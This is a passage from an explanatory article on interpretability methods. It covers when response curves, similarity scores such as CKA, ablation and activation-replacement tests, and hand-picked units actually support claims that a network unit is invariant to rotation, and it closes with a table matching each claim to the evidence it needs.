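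Better design can make a network more robust. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a vision transformer built to avoid aliasing had higher worst-case accuracy under realistic shifts than ordinary vision transformers did.

For a single unit, the experimenter can easily remedy this by plotting some individual curves next to the average, along with the lowest activation each image reaches.

### Premise 3: the similarity score tracks what the network does

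Many flat curves plot a similarity score rather than an activation. A high score does not guarantee that the rest of the network will respond similarly to the two inputs, although this is usually assumed. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14 per cent of their length, and the effect of that difference depends on its direction.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (1, 10), and the network answers "dog" whenever unit 1 is positive. A rotation that changes the activations to (−0.4, 10) gives a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the answer changes. Another rotation that changes them to (1, −10) gives −0.98, but the answer stays the same. The cosine similarity mostly reflects unit 2, which the answer doesn't depend on.

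Wani and colleagues observed both kinds of mismatch. When they shifted an image, its representation had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the original, but the model's answer changed at some shift for one image in six. Writing text across the image lowered the similarity to 0.87, moving the representation almost as far as replacing the image would, but 81 per cent of answers stayed the same.

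The margin between the most likely answers also matters, because when it is small, a slight change in activations can change which answer comes first. Jung and colleagues looked for the token at which a model's reasoning about an altered image first departed from its reasoning about the original. They repeated the search after each departure and collected 2,775 such tokens. At 93 per cent of them, the two most likely tokens had probabilities less than 0.3 apart, compared with 11.7 per cent of other tokens. Plotting this margin next to the similarity score would show where a high score is least reassuring.

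CKA, which compares the similarities between inputs before and after a transformation, also has critics. Schlesinger and colleagues use it but note that similarity scores need not track a model's behaviour, citing Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) and Davari and colleagues (2022). They also cite Murphy and colleagues (2024), who found that small samples can inflate CKA. Simple calculations show how each problem can arise.

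CKA can stay close to 1 even when a transformation changes the network's behaviour, because it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has two independent units, with variances of 100 and 1, and the network's answer depends only on the second. If a transformation leaves the first unit alone and replaces the second's activations with unrelated numbers of the same variance, the answers become random. With many inputs, CKA is still 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999.

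Sample size can be just as misleading. The standard estimate of CKA between two sets of independent, normally distributed random activations is about d/(d + n), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of activations per input. With 4,096 activations, these unrelated representations score 0.99 on 50 inputs and still score 0.29 on 10,000. Schlesinger and colleagues use an estimator that corrects this bias, and also compare each score with one for shuffled pairs, which would reveal the inflation.

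CKA can also be too low. Schlesinger and colleagues gave each distinct output of an equivariant filter an arbitrary new label. This loses no information, since the list of labels can be used to reverse it, but CKA fell almost to the level of shuffled pairs. In another test they replaced the outputs with a longer list that included squared values, again without losing information, and CKA was 0.74. The low score for arbitrary labels may be reasonable, because the next layer of a real network could not easily undo the relabelling. The score for the squares is harder to justify, because the original values are easy to recover.

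Similarity scores are still useful. They take little compute, and a large difference between two layers is usually meaningful. An experimenter can test whether a score tracks a given network's behaviour by checking whether the images with the lowest similarity are also the ones for which the network's answer changes. Krey and colleagues ran a similar check on edited bedroom photographs and found that similarity was a poor guide to changes in the network's answers.

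### Premise 4: the network uses what was measured

A unit can have a perfect curve and no influence on the network's output. The dog unit could respond to every dog at every angle, but if all its outgoing weights were zero, deleting it would change no output. The same would be true if the weights were large but their effects cancelled in the next layer. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle but can hardly do weekday arithmetic, so the circle may be a real example of structure that a network doesn't use for the task.

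The two standard tests change activations inside the network while the input stays the same. In ablation, the experimenter removes the unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and records how much the output changes. In activation replacement, the experimenter records the unit's activation for one input and inserts it while the network processes another.

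Both tests are more informative when run at every step of a sweep than at a single step. If the network uses the dog unit regardless of orientation, ablating it should lower the network's score for "dog" by a similar amount at 0°, 90° and 180°. Inserting the unit's activation for a dog while the network processes pictures of cats should raise that score at each angle too. The experimenter can plot these effects against the angle as a second response curve.

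The two curves can differ. Suppose the dog unit's activation stays constant as the picture rotates, and the score for "dog" is that activation multiplied by another unit's, which falls from 1 to 0 as the picture turns upside down. The dog unit is invariant to rotation, but its effect on the score disappears at 180°.

If the network uses an orientation-tuned unit to represent the angle, then replacing the unit's activation on the upright picture with its activation on the picture rotated by 60° should move the network's estimate of the angle towards 60°. This might require replacing the activations of a whole family of units, since neighbouring units would otherwise keep their activations for 0°.

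A unit can matter even if intervening on it has no effect. If two units respond to dogs and the next layer takes the larger activation, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both could stop the network from recognising dogs. Experimenters should therefore ablate groups of similar units as well as single ones.

An effect on the output can also be misleading. If a unit's activation always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives the next layer activations that no input produces. The output may then change because these activations are unusual, even if the unit's normal variation hardly matters. Using the unit's average, or its activation for another real input, is safer. But inserting one unit's activation for a dog among the other units' activations for a cat can still produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

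Replacing activations along a direction, instead of in whole units, adds a less obvious danger. Take two units, A and B, where only B affects the output:

| | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture 1 with picture 2's component along (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two pictures differ only in A, which the output ignores. But replacing the component along the direction (1, 1) also changes B, and so changes the output. An experimenter might conclude that the network uses this direction to tell the pictures apart, even though the output is 0 for both. Replacing all of the layer's activations is a useful check. Here it would have no effect, and the experimenter should be suspicious if replacing part of the layer has more effect than replacing all of it.

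Jung and colleagues' attempt to repair changed answers illustrates how hard it is to interpret a successful intervention. They recorded a layer's activations for pairs of images that led to different answers and found the main directions in which the activations differed. As the model answered questions about new images, they weakened its activations along these directions whenever the two most likely next tokens were close in probability. On the science questions, this restored 64.5 per cent of the answers that Qwen3-VL-8B had changed when the exposure changed, and kept 87.9 per cent of those it hadn't.

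This is only weak evidence that the directions carry whatever caused the answers to change. VCD, an existing method that adjusts the choice of words without using these directions, restored 60.7 per cent and kept 84.6 per cent. When two answers are nearly tied, many different interventions can apparently restore the original one. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku offers stronger evidence, because the researchers moved the character count by known amounts and checked that the predictions changed to match.

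### Premise 5: the units shown are typical

Papers tend to show their clearest curves. This is reasonable for explaining a result, but readers may assume the units shown are representative of the layer. The ten hand-picked curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, are not representative of theirs.

Selection can even make units appear tuned when none are. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units whose activations at 12 angles are normally distributed random numbers. The experimenter fits a single smooth wave to each unit's curve, choosing the wave's height and position freely. The chance that the wave explains a share R² or more of the variation is (1 − R²)^4.5. With a threshold of R² = 0.5, this chance is 4.4 per cent, so about 181 units would pass. The best of them would typically have an R² of about 0.85 and look convincing in a figure.

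In a typical test, a trained network always produces the same activations for the same picture, so they aren't random in this sense. But a unit's peak may still come from a quirk of one photograph, such as a patch of grass that happens to line up at 40°. Researchers can avoid this by choosing units using some photographs and plotting their curves for others, since chance peaks shouldn't recur at the same angle.

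Fixing the prediction before running the sweep is better still. For the dog unit, the experimenter could write, "On 200 new dog photographs, rotated in steps of 10°, unit 212 will stay within 20 per cent of its upright activation at every step for at least 90 per cent of photographs." This settles the unit, the range, the step size and the measure of success, which are otherwise easy to adjust after seeing the results. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of unit. Kvinge and colleagues' ranking of two types of network reversed when they switched from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity.

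Azulay and Weiss show a good way to check whether examples are typical. Earlier papers, including one of their own, had shown striking cases in which a tiny shift changed a network's answer. Azulay and Weiss measured how often this happened in six networks on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. The rate varied a lot with the network and the kind of shift, which they couldn't have learned from a few examples.

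The same approach works for units. If an experimenter draws 50 units at random from a layer and all of them pass a test, probably fewer than about 6 per cent of the layer's units would fail (at 95 per cent confidence). If only 3 of the 50 pass, that is also worth reporting, because readers can use it to estimate how rare passing units are.

Selecting units is harmless when the claim is only that a certain kind of unit exists. It becomes a problem when a paper generalizes from one unit to the layer or the network.

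### Claims and the evidence they need

The table starts with the weakest claim about the dog unit. Each later claim generally also needs the evidence in the rows above it, although a claim about one named unit doesn't need the row on typical units. Kvinge and colleagues warn that apparent invariance on images far from the training data may be insensitivity, so the baseline should use the same kind of images as the sweep.

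| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The unit's average activation stayed about the same in this sweep. | The response curve, with its range and step size |
| The unit is invariant to rotation on average, for photographs like these. | New photographs, and a baseline of unrelated photographs |
| The unit is invariant for nearly every photograph. | Individual curves, fine steps, and the worst value for each photograph |
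| The unit is selective for dogs at every angle. | Sweeps of other animals and of objects that resemble dogs, and a search for images without dogs that activate the unit |
| Units like this are typical of the layer. | A random sample of units, with the test fixed in advance |
| The network uses the unit to recognise dogs at every angle. | Ablation and activation replacement at each step, alone and in groups, with control interventions |
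| The network represents dogs independently of their orientation. | The same tests on the whole set of units or directions involved, with images from several sources and a search for inputs that break the pattern |
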